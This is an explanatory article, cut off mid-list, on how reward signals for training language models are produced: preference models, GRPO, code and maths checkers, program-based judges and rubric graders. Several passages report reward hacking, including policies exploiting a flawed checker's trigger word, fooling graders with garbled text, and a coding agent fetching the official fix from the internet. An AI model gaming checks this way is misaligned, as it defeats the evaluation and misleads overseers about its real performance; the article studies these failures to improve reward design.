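# Trade-offs among reward modelling approaches for training language models

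## What a reward signal does in training, and four ways to produce one

Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question well. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant or a solver of mathematics problems. Much of post-training depends on a reward, which is a number attached to an answer, higher for better answers. That number can come from a program, another language model or a statistical model of people's choices. The source affects how fast training runs, which tasks it can cover and how it goes wrong.

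Post-training usually begins without a reward. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect good answers and train the model to reproduce them token by token, just as it earlier learned to reproduce ordinary text. But recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason later work turned to comparisons between answers.

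In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, receives a prompt and samples an answer, called a rollout. A reward function scores the rollout, and the training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert writes the core of all these algorithms as the product of the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more likely and a number for how good the answer was. The reward affects the update only through that number, so the policy receives no explanation of its score.

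Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the policy close to the kinds of answers on which the reward is accurate. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a frozen copy, usually the SFT model. According to Lambert, many projects that train on program-checked answers now omit this penalty.

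### From comparisons to a score

For most questions, people find it hard to score an answer but fairly easy to say which of two answers they prefer. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. To turn these pairs into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores lead to choices, and they usually use the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952.

As Lambert sets it out, the model gives each answer a positive strength p and takes the chance that answer 1 beats answer 2 to be p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). An answer of strength 3 beats an answer of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as p = exp(r) lets the score r be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r₁) then gives

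P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))) = sigmoid(r₁ − r₂).

The sigmoid, or logistic function, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of −2 gives 0.12.

A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. Its developers look for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. The probability of all the choices together is a product with one factor per pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns something to maximise into something to minimise. Each pair therefore contributes

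loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the preferred answer 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and the correction to the parameters is larger.

This loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes no probability, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself, and a 3 on one prompt is not evidence of a better answer than a 1 on another. Most developers also discard information about how strongly the labeller preferred the winner. Lambert reports that Meta included a margin for preference strength in the loss for its Llama 2 models, then removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

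Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward can be calculated from the best policy under the KL penalty. It equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under that policy and its probability under the frozen copy, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Developers can therefore substitute this expression for r in the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy directly on preference pairs, without sampling new answers during training.

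### From scores to updates

A raw reward is awkward to learn from. A score of 0.6 is good news on a hard prompt and bad news on an easy one, so training algorithms use the advantage, which is roughly the amount by which an answer beat expectations. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much early work, estimates the expectation with an additional model about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the expectation:

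advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose four rollouts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and each reward lies 0.5 from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes the two correct answers more probable and the two wrong ones less probable. If only one of the four answers were correct, its advantage would be +1.73 and each wrong answer's would be −0.58.

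If all four rollouts receive the same reward, whether all are right or all are wrong, every difference from the mean is zero. Every advantage is then zero too (implementations guard against dividing by zero), and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a more exact version of this for right-or-wrong rewards. If k of G rollouts are correct, the update is a direction that contrasts the correct answers with the incorrect ones, multiplied by √(k(G − k)) / G. That multiplier is largest when half the rollouts are correct and zero when all or none are.

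Unanimous groups are common. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about two out of three groups. Bay and Yearick used measured solve rates for the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset to estimate that 44% of groups of eight are unanimous. The training system *DAPO* (2025) discards such groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full, which requires extra rollouts and extra scores.

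Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences between rewards when the scores have finer gradations than right and wrong. Rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1. This is useful if the 0.01 gap reflects a real difference in quality, but if the gap is scoring noise, the policy trains on it as strongly as it would on the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

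*DeepSeekMath* describes an early GRPO run that sampled 64 answers per question and scored each with a reward model. The run raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set.

### Best-of-N and reward hacking

A reward is also useful without training. In best-of-N sampling, the model produces N answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. If the reward is perfect and the model is right 20% of the time, the chance of getting a correct answer is 20% with one sample, 59% with four and 97% with sixteen. The compute needed grows in proportion to N, while each further sample raises the chance of a correct answer by less.

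With an imperfect reward, accuracy can fall as N rises. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models selection as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. If correct answers score higher on average but the scores of incorrect answers vary much more, the top-scoring answer among a handful of samples is probably correct. Among thousands of samples, it is probably a wrong answer that the reward overrates.

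This is a case of reward hacking: the reward goes up without any improvement in what it was meant to measure. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) links it to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. Training creates the same problem in a more lasting form, because the policy shifts towards whatever scores well and produces more of it on every later prompt. This can happen without any intent on the model's part. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) list answer length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases among the superficial features that preference-based reward models tend to pick up. A policy trained on a reward that favours length will write longer answers, even when the extra length doesn't help.

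### One question about a dose, scored in four ways

Suppose a patient is prescribed 300 mg of a medicine that comes as a syrup with 120 mg in every 5 ml. The patient asks how much to take and what to do after forgetting a dose. The policy produces two rollouts, answers A and B, which both give the right volume, 12.5 ml. Answer A also advises against taking a double dose to catch up, while answer B recommends taking one.

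The way to score the two answers that takes the fewest resources is to run a program that extracts the volume from each and compares it with 12.5. The program returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Both answers get 1, which is correct for the arithmetic but doesn't account for the dangerous half of answer B.

Another way is to have a language model grade each answer against a rubric, a list of written criteria with weights. For this prompt the rubric might contain "gives 12.5 ml" (weight 5), "warns against doubling a dose" (weight 4) and "suggests asking a pharmacist if unsure" (weight 1). If the reward is the weighted share of criteria satisfied, answer A scores 0.9 and answer B 0.5. This method depends on the person or model that wrote the rubric having thought to include the warning, and on the grading model grading the answers correctly.

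A latent-variable method computes the reward using a quantity that nobody observes. For example, some patients may want a one-line answer and others the full calculation, but the data do not record which patients want which. The method infers each patient's preference from their earlier choices and scores new answers accordingly, so a terse version of answer A could score high for one patient and lower for another. The hidden quantity can also be the reasoning that leads to an answer. The reward can then be the probability that the policy gives to a known reference answer after that reasoning.

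With synthetic preference data, a model labels answers in advance. For example, it compares pairs of answers to thousands of medical questions, and developers fit a reward model to its choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. If that reward model scores answer A at 1.8 and answer B at −0.4, the predicted chance that the labelling model would prefer A is 90%. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes the common method as sampling several answers from one model and having a human annotator, a reward model or a model-based judge pick the better and the worse. The data are synthetic when a model writes the answers, supplies the labels or does both.

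One system can belong to several of these four families at once, because the families describe different things. A program and a rubric grader are ways to compute a score, a latent variable is an assumption about what produced the data, and synthetic preference data is a source of labels. For example, a language model can follow a rubric to label synthetic pairs, a practice Rafailov and colleagues described in 2023, and a reward model with a hidden variable for taste can then train on those pairs. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a program check is mathematically a rubric with a single criterion. Even the plain Bradley-Terry model assumes an unobserved strength behind every answer, so the label "latent variable" is useful only for methods that infer something beyond that one score.

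The overlap is harder to see because papers use "verifier" for different things. Bay and Yearick use it for a program that compares answers or runs tests. The 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K used it for language models trained to predict whether a solution is correct, and Gunjal and colleagues use it for a language model that checks multiple-choice answers. From here on, "checker" means a program that scores an answer without calling a language model, and "grader" means a language model that scores an answer, with or without a rubric.

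### Speed, quality, scalability and breadth

Speed is the time needed to produce one score or, when many run in parallel, the throughput, which is the number of answers or pairs scored per second. It matters because training requires many scores. A grader that checks ten criteria one at a time for each of sixteen rollouts makes 160 calls before the policy receives an update from that prompt. Speed depends on hardware and on how many requests run together, so a time per score is hard to interpret without knowing both.

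The quality of a reward signal can mean two things, and a signal can be good in one sense but poor in the other. The first is agreement with a reference, such as a physician's judgement or a known correct answer. For reward models, the standard measure of this agreement is accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the model puts in the right order. The second is how good the policy becomes, by some independent test, after learning from the reward.

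Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that high accuracy does not guarantee a good result. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the speed of learning also depends on how far apart the scores are for the answers the policy is likely to give. A reward model can therefore order every pair correctly but train the policy slowly, because it gives all the likely answers nearly the same score. For a simplified policy, they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that gets almost every pair wrong. They constructed this case to be extreme, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same interplay between accuracy and spread. GRPO's rescaling can stretch small gaps, but it cannot create a gap between answers with equal scores. Spacing doesn't matter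 in best-of-N, because a reward model that orders the candidates correctly always picks the best one.

Scalability is how the resources required and the benefit gained grow with the amount of data, where data may mean prompts, preference pairs, rubrics or reference answers. It is different from speed. A checker can return its score almost instantly and still scale badly if a person has to write new tests for every new prompt. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric-based rewards, describes a limit of this kind in both hand-written rules and reward models that need human comparisons. The benefit keeps growing only if additional examples improve the policy rather than repeat what it learned from earlier ones.

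Breadth is the range of tasks for which the signal exists. Arithmetic and coding are verifiable domains because a program can check the answer. Advice on a missed dose is not verifiable in this way, and the syrup question shows that a single prompt can have both verifiable and unverifiable parts. A broad signal can still be a poor one, because a grader will return a number for nearly any text, including text it cannot judge well.

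## Rewards computed by programs

The simplest checker for a mathematics problem extracts the final answer from a rollout and compares it with a reference answer. The comparison can be an exact string match, a numerical comparison with some tolerance, or an algebraic test of whether two expressions are equal. For code, a checker runs the rollout on unit tests, which are inputs with known correct outputs. Developers often add rules about form, such as a small reward for putting the answer where the checker can find it, or a penalty for exceeding a length limit.

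### How checkers go wrong

A false negative is a correct answer that the checker rejects, typically because the policy wrote it in an unexpected form. A false positive is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, such as a program that passes every test but fails on other inputs.

Both errors narrow the gap in reward between right and wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, express this with one number. Suppose a checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the average gap is

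J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b.

A perfect checker has a J of 1. A J of 0 means the reward carries no information about correctness, and a negative J means the checker accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of 0.90. A language model grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50.

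In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the errors of three widely used mathematics checkers. They sampled answers to 1,000 questions from each of four training sets and had GPT-4o label which answers were correct. GPT-4o's labels closely matched human judgements on 1,000 examples. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on a harder set, Skywork-OR1. The share of correct answers accepted also fell as policies got stronger, because strong policies solve problems whose answers are harder to match by rule. On general-science questions, that share dropped below 60%.

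Rule-based checkers can reject quite ordinary correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues give the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which a checker may treat as different. *TinyV* (2025) identifies natural language in the answer or the reference as the main cause of false negatives. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The audit also found that one checker wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

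With GRPO, a false negative can cause an update where there should be none. Suppose all eight rollouts for a prompt are correct, but one gives the time as 180 minutes instead of 3 hours, and the checker rejects it. A perfect checker would give all eight the same reward, so there would be no update. This checker gives seven of them 1 and the other 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the rejected answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each, and the update makes the rejected answer less likely even though it is correct.

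Training can tolerate a lot of error in the rewards if the errors are random. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. The tolerance depends on the model being trained, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with the rewards flipped for 30% of the questions.

False positives do much more damage when the policy can trigger them at will. In arithmetic tasks with a deliberately flawed checker, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the word "python" triggered a false positive. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than the error rate, so J alone is a poor predictor of training outcomes.

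### Rules and graders in mathematics

One way to reduce false negatives is to have a language model recheck every answer that the rules reject. Huang, Zeng and colleagues built such a hybrid from a rule-based checker and an off-the-shelf grader with 1.5 billion parameters. The policy they trained with it averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 55.0% with the rules alone, but training took 25.7% longer.

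The researchers then fine-tuned a grader of the same size to recognise equivalent answers. This grader did better on a fixed set of labelled answers but worse as a reward, and the policy peaked at only 55.6% because it had found patterns that the grader accepted regardless of the mathematics. The researchers also tested a range of graders with empty characters and garbled text. Graders that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict were easy to fool, while those that gave a verdict directly were much more robust. A training run with one of these more robust graders showed no reward hacking.

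Whether a grader is worth the extra time also depends on how hard the answers are to verify. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared a popular rule-based checker with 13 graders on 168 answers that are hard to compare, and then trained policies with both kinds of reward. A strong grader mattered much more when the training data were harder to verify. For short numerical answers, rules are mostly sufficient.

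### Unit tests for code

Unit tests tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding the tests of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 80-fold lowered measured pass rates by up to 28.9%. Better tests accept fewer wrong programs. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) took 216 repaired programs that had passed their tests but differed from the reference solution, and submitted them to the full hidden tests on LeetCode, a programming-practice site. Four failed, a false-positive rate of 1.85%.

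These rates describe programs that nobody optimised to pass bad tests. Gupta and Joshi report that a persistent attacker found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. Reinforcement learning is partly a search of this kind, so the low rates can be misleading. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats reward hacking as a special case of false positives and gives the example of a coding agent that retrieves the official fix from the internet.

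Studies differ on how much leaky tests hurt training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on tests with natural gaps and training on much larger suites. The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, without a corresponding change in performance on held-out problems. All 55 of the wrong but passing programs examined were distinct, and untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, so there was no single trick to reinforce. In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), adding problems with weak tests, or with tests that rejected correct code, led to early convergence on inferior policies and sometimes to a complete collapse of training. The two results are compatible if the damage depends on whether the policy can learn a pattern in the errors.

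Adding more tests only partly solves the problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) found that generated tests removed many false positives but sometimes rejected correct programs. Some tests used inputs so large that most correct solutions ran out of time, and others used inputs that the problem statement ruled out.

### Making tests at scale

In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used language models to write tests, because writing them by hand is slow. They began with about 124,000 Python questions from existing datasets. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question in a standard format and wrote around 20 tests for it without running any code. Many of these tests were wrong, so a stronger coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, wrote a solution to each question, and the pipeline deleted every test that the solution failed. It then dropped questions with fewer than five remaining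 tests. This left about 87,000 questions with 1.38 million tests.

This filter keeps the tests on which two models agree, and these are not always the correct ones. If the stronger model misreads a question, its solution will fail good tests and pass bad ones. Zeng and colleagues trained reward models on filtered and unfiltered tests and used them to choose the best of 16 programs written by Llama-3.1-8B. The filter still raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 47.7%.

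The tests can supply a reward directly, or they can produce preference pairs for a reward model. To build such pairs, Zeng and colleagues sampled 16 programs per question and kept a pair only if the better program passed more than 80% of its tests, its pass rate was more than 40 percentage points above the other's, and the other program passed at least one test. The last condition removed programs that failed every test because of a trivial syntax error or a missing package. About 300,000 pairs met the conditions.

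In reinforcement learning, the direct reward was 1 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B without prior instruction training, this reward raised the average over several coding benchmarks from 44.4% to 52.3%, while the reward model raised it to 49.1%. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the policy was hacking the reward model. For a general-purpose starting model, however, the reward model did slightly better than the direct reward (51.5% against 50.9%).

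### Checking code without running it

Running tests takes time, and a program that is almost right may pass no more of them than nonsense does. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared an execution reward, the share of tests passed, with four rewards that take less compute. The format reward is 1 if the checker can extract any code from the answer, and the syntax reward is 1 if the code parses. The static-checking reward comes from Pylint, a tool that looks for undefined names, unreachable code and poor style without running the program. Its score is out of 10, so they divided it by 10. The similarity reward measures resemblance to a reference solution.

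Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained on hard questions from the AceCoder data. Two were autoregressive, writing one token at a time. The other two were diffusion models, which start from a masked answer and fill it in over a fixed number of steps. For the autoregressive Qwen2.5-Coder, execution was the best reward on HumanEval, raising accuracy from 88.4% to 91.5%, while static checking lowered it to 85.4%. For Dream-Coder, a diffusion model, static checking raised accuracy from 70.1% to 73.8% and execution lowered it to 68.3%.

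Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking is the more reliable choice on three of the four models, but their detailed results are more mixed. Across four models and five benchmarks, static checking beat execution 12 times, lost 7 times and tied once. Some of the margins are tiny. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the half-point lead of static checking on the second autoregressive model, Seed-Coder, amounts to one problem. Each configuration also used a single random seed. Pylint doesn't take the question as input, so it will give a high score to a tidy program that solves the wrong problem. The results show that its score can be a useful training signal, but they are weak evidence that it is better than execution.

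The rewards differ more clearly in training time. Compared with the format and syntax rewards, execution multiplied training time by 2.06 for Qwen2.5-Coder and by 1.93 for Seed-Coder, while static checking added almost nothing. For the diffusion models, training took about the same time with every kind of reward because generating the answers was the bottleneck.

Ouyang and colleagues also found that summing format and execution rewards reduced the HumanEval accuracy of DiffuCoder, a diffusion model, from 65.2% to 47.6%. Accuracy recovered to 64.6% when they introduced rewards for format, syntax, static checking and execution in stages, each after the policy had done well enough on the previous one.

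### Programs that judge open-ended text

These checkers need a reference answer, a set of tests or the rules of a programming language, and a question such as what to do about a missed dose has none of these. *Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) extends scoring by programs to such questions with a system called PAJAMA. A language model writes scoring programs once, and the programs then compare answers without further model calls.

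The system starts with ten rubrics, each describing a quality that code can measure at least approximately: relevance, language, completeness, signs of factual reliability, logical coherence, conciseness, visible reasoning, expressions of uncertainty, organisation and specific evidence. A rubric can also be used to prompt a grader, but that requires model calls for every answer. Claude Opus 4.6 receives one rubric at a time with ten example comparisons and writes a short Python function that takes a question and an answer and returns a number. For example, a relevance function might count the words that the question and answer share. The system removes near-duplicates as it goes and ends up with a pool of 80 candidate programs for each dataset.

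The programs use different scales, so PAJAMA rescales each one's scores to between 0 and 1. If a program's scores for the two answers differ by more than a threshold, it votes for the higher-scoring answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each program has its own threshold between 0 and 0.14, set to maximise its accuracy on up to 500 labelled validation pairs. PAJAMA discards programs that do worse than chance on these pairs and keeps the best of the rest, which left 8 to 21 programs depending on the dataset.

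A statistical model then combines the votes. Without knowing the correct verdicts, it estimates each program's accuracy from how often the programs agree, and it gives more weight to the more accurate ones. The simplest such model assumes that programs make errors independently, and it gives a program with accuracy p a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose a program with 70% accuracy votes for answer A and two with 60% accuracy vote for answer B. The first has a weight of 0.85 and the other two have a combined weight of 0.81. The model therefore favours A by only 0.04, which corresponds to a 51% probability that A is correct.

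PAJAMA can send such uncertain pairs to a grader when every program abstains, when the combined probability is close to 50%, or when the votes are badly split, with a cutoff that the user chooses. For the missed-dose question, two answers that differ only in whether they recommend a double dose share most of their words and structure, so many programs would probably abstain. But if the answer recommending the double dose were better organised, the programs could agree on it with high confidence, and no grader would see the pair.

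### Accuracy, speed and bias

Huang, Qiu and Sala tested the programs on five sets of preference pairs. Without any grader, the programs chose the preferred answer 78.11% of the time on average. Among the graders, GPT-5 Thinking reached 85.72%, GPT-4.1 reached 87.68%, and Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model with openly available weights, reached 87.77%. GPT-4 labelled two of the datasets, so part of this accuracy is agreement with another language model.

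The programs processed about 439 pairs per second, about 47 times as many as the 9.3 processed by OLMo-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter grader of similar accuracy (79.70%). The programs ran on 24 processor threads and the grader ran on one graphics card, so the ratio would differ on other hardware, though the hardware would have to be very different to close the gap.

Escalation works best with a mediocre grader. OLMo-2-7B alone was right 75.0% of the time. When PAJAMA sent it only the most uncertain 32% of pairs, the combination reached 80.0%, higher than either the programs or the grader alone. It was also faster. The programs took about 2.3 milliseconds per pair and the grader about 59, so the average time was

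2.3 + 0.324 × 59 ≈ 21 milliseconds,

or 47 pairs per second, against about 16 when every pair went to the grader as well. With the stronger Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy kept rising as PAJAMA escalated more pairs, and it was highest when the grader judged them all. Escalating 42% gave 84.8% accuracy at a little over twice the speed. With a strong grader, then, the programs save time at some cost in accuracy.

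To test for bias, the researchers took pairs of equally good answers and changed one answer in ways that should not affect its quality, such as adding emojis, irrelevant citations or padding. They also swapped the order of the two answers. The programs' verdicts changed in 12.1% of cases on average, less often than those of any of the nine graders in the comparison. Most of this advantage comes from the order test. A program scores each answer separately, so swapping them has no effect, while the graders' verdicts changed in 40% to 94% of cases. On the other four tests, the programs' average was 15.1%, and six of the nine graders had lower averages.

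Programs are easier to repair, though. A coding agent edited them to remove features such as bonuses for bullet points, and the average on those four tests fell to 9.5%. The edits had mixed results with decorative formatting. Verdicts changed less often, but the decorated answer won slightly more often than before.

### Training a reward model on the programs' verdicts

Huang, Qiu and Sala also used the programs to label training data. They relabelled 20,000 pairs from Prometheus, a dataset that GPT-4 had labelled, and trained one reward model on each set of labels, starting from Qwen2.5-3B and using the Bradley-Terry loss. Writing the programs cost $7.21, while they estimated that the GPT-4 labels cost $363.97. They tested both reward models on other Prometheus pairs and on RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

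| Percentage of pairs in the right order | Program labels | GPT-4 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus test pairs | 92.20 | 97.23 |
| RewardBench: Chat | 79.33 | 68.44 |
| RewardBench: Chat Hard | 30.04 | 38.82 |
| RewardBench: Reasoning | 60.58 | 55.70 |
| RewardBench: Safety | 53.38 | 45.95 |
| RewardBench: average of the four | 55.83 | 52.23 |

The accuracy on Prometheus is lower partly because GPT-4 supplied the test's correct answers, which gives an advantage to a reward model trained to imitate GPT-4. RewardBench is more independent, and on average the reward model trained on the cheap labels scored higher on it. But random guessing would score 50 on RewardBench, so neither reward model is good.

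The Chat Hard score of 30.04 is worse than random guessing, which would score about 50. The reward model prefers the worse answer in about 70% of pairs, so its preferences are negatively correlated with quality on this set. Many of the pairs set a correct answer against a more polished one that does not follow the instruction. In one subset, where the worse answer responds to a similar but different instruction, the reward model scored only 14.93. Programs that count details, shared words and signs of organisation would tend to favour such answers. Using these scores as a training reward would push the policy towards polished answers to the wrong question. The model trained on GPT-4 labels also scored below chance on Chat Hard, so the programs are not the only cause.

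An earlier experiment also casts doubt on the comparison with GPT-4. In *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025) tested an earlier version of PAJAMA with six criteria and 52 programs, which GPT-4o wrote for $0.053. They trained a different small model on about 60,000 Prometheus pairs. Trained on GPT-4 labels, it scored 91.90 on Chat and 82.26 on Reasoning, far above the 68.44 and 55.70 in the later experiment. Trained on program labels, it scored 75.00 and 59.54. The programs' lead in 2026 may therefore reflect a weak result for the GPT-4 labels as much as better programs. Neither experiment used the reward models to train a policy, so their effect on policy training is unknown.

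### When writing a program pays off

The cost of writing programs is fixed, while a grader adds a cost for every pair. The two are equal when

number of pairs = cost of writing the programs / grader's cost per pair.

In the Prometheus experiment, GPT-4 cost $363.97 for 20,000 pairs, or about 1.8 cents per pair. The programs cost $7.21 in total, so they become cheaper than GPT-4 after about 396 pairs and are about 50 times cheaper at 20,000. If the grader cost a tenth as much, the break-even point would be about 3,960 pairs. The calculation leaves out the cost of the validation labels and treats the two sets of labels as equally good.

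*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) found a similar number for a different task, labelling how relevant documents are to a search topic, such as when the Salvation Army was founded. For each topic, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three programs that each checked whether a document was on the subject, contained an answer, gave an exact answer and was mainly about the question. A fixed formula turned each program's results into a grade from 0 to 3, and the system averaged the three grades and rounded down. Writing the programs cost $0.17 to $0.49 per topic. Once a topic had roughly 200 to 350 documents, the programs were cheaper than Claude Sonnet 5.5, which graded up to 100 passages per request.

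That break-even point applies to each topic separately, whereas PAJAMA uses one set of programs for a whole dataset. In reinforcement learning with 16 rollouts per prompt, training would have to return to the same prompt 13 to 22 times before a program written for that prompt broke even. A set of programs shared by all prompts would reach PAJAMA's break-even point within about 25 prompts, if scoring one rollout costs about as much as judging one pair.

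A program can be shared across datasets or topics only when its criteria are general. Criteria such as good organisation apply to almost any answer, whereas a check for evidence about the Salvation Army is no help with other topics. Moving PAJAMA's programs from one dataset to another reduced accuracy by only 1.6 points on average, after recalibration. But when Agichtein and colleagues used one program for all search topics, it failed. On three collections of web passages, its agreement with human assessors, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between −0.09 and 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Topic-specific programs scored between 0.48 and 0.65, about the same as Sonnet.

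Even topic-specific programs had trouble with paraphrase. They were typically about 70 lines long and relied mostly on word lists and text patterns. For the query "what is cold bridging", every program searched for "cold bridge", "heat bridge" or "thermal bridge". One passage described anything in a wall that isn't insulation as a bridge that heat and cold travel across. The human assessor and Sonnet both gave it 2, but the programs gave it 0. On two of the collections, the programs gave 0 to more than a quarter of the passages that assessors had given the top grade. Including 16 human-labelled passages in the prompt for each topic reduced that share to below 9%.

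The programs also did worse than Sonnet on collections of longer documents with detailed topic descriptions. On articles about COVID-19, their alpha was 0.51, compared with Sonnet's 0.68. Results also depended on which model wrote the programs. When the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B wrote them, alpha on one of the passage collections fell from 0.65 to 0.34.

Agichtein and colleagues did not test whether someone who knew a program's rules could write text to satisfy them, and they list keyword stuffing as a problem for future work. This is a serious gap for a training reward, because a policy could learn to insert a phrase such as "thermal bridge" without seeing the code.

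## Rewards from written rubrics graded by a language model

A language model grader can detect a paraphrase that a word list misses, and it can apply criteria that are hard to express in code, such as whether an answer clearly refers the user to emergency care. For each rollout, the grader marks every criterion in the prompt's rubric as met or not met, and a formula combines these marks with the criteria's weights to give a single reward.

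Rubrics come from educational assessment, where they range from one overall judgement to separate scores for several qualities. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call a rubric atomic if every criterion is a yes-or-no statement. The usual reward formula assumes this kind. As *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sets it out, desirable features have positive weights, harmful ones have negative weights, and

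reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights).

Any result below 0 counts as 0.

A rubric for the syrup question might contain "gives 12.5 ml" (weight 5), "warns against doubling a dose" (3), "suggests asking a pharmacist if unsure" (2) and "recommends doubling a dose" (−4). The positive weights add up to 10, so an answer that gives the volume and suggests asking a pharmacist, but doesn't discuss doubling, scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. If it also recommends doubling a dose, it scores (5 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.3.

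Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative weights by rewording each penalty as something the answer should not do, and they divide by the sum of all the weights. The same two answers would then score 11/14 = 0.79 and 7/14 = 0.50. The two formulas are equivalent for GRPO unless a score is clipped at 0, because GRPO's normalisation within each group cancels any constant shift or rescaling.

This way of combining marks is called explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the grader sees the whole rubric at once and returns a single rating. With ten criteria and sixteen rollouts, implicit aggregation takes 16 calls instead of 160. But the score becomes harder to trace to individual criteria, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026).

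### The Rubrics as Rewards experiments

Gunjal and colleagues built two training sets of about 20,000 prompts each, one in medicine and one in science. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science rubrics, both using reference answers. The rubrics had 7.5 criteria on average.

One medical prompt is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis. The standard formula gives 780 mEq, but the reference answer is only about 150 mEq, because correcting the whole deficit quickly is dangerous. Under the rubric, a response earns 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending about 150 mEq and 4 for explaining why the correction should be partial, with smaller weights for other details. A checker that compared final numbers would cover only the 150 mEq recommendation.

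The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO for 300 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini was the grader. Gunjal and colleagues compared five rewards:

- a rating from 1 to 10 with no further guidance, which they call Direct-Likert after the Likert rating scale
- a rating from 1 to 10 with a reference answer for comparison, called Reference-Likert
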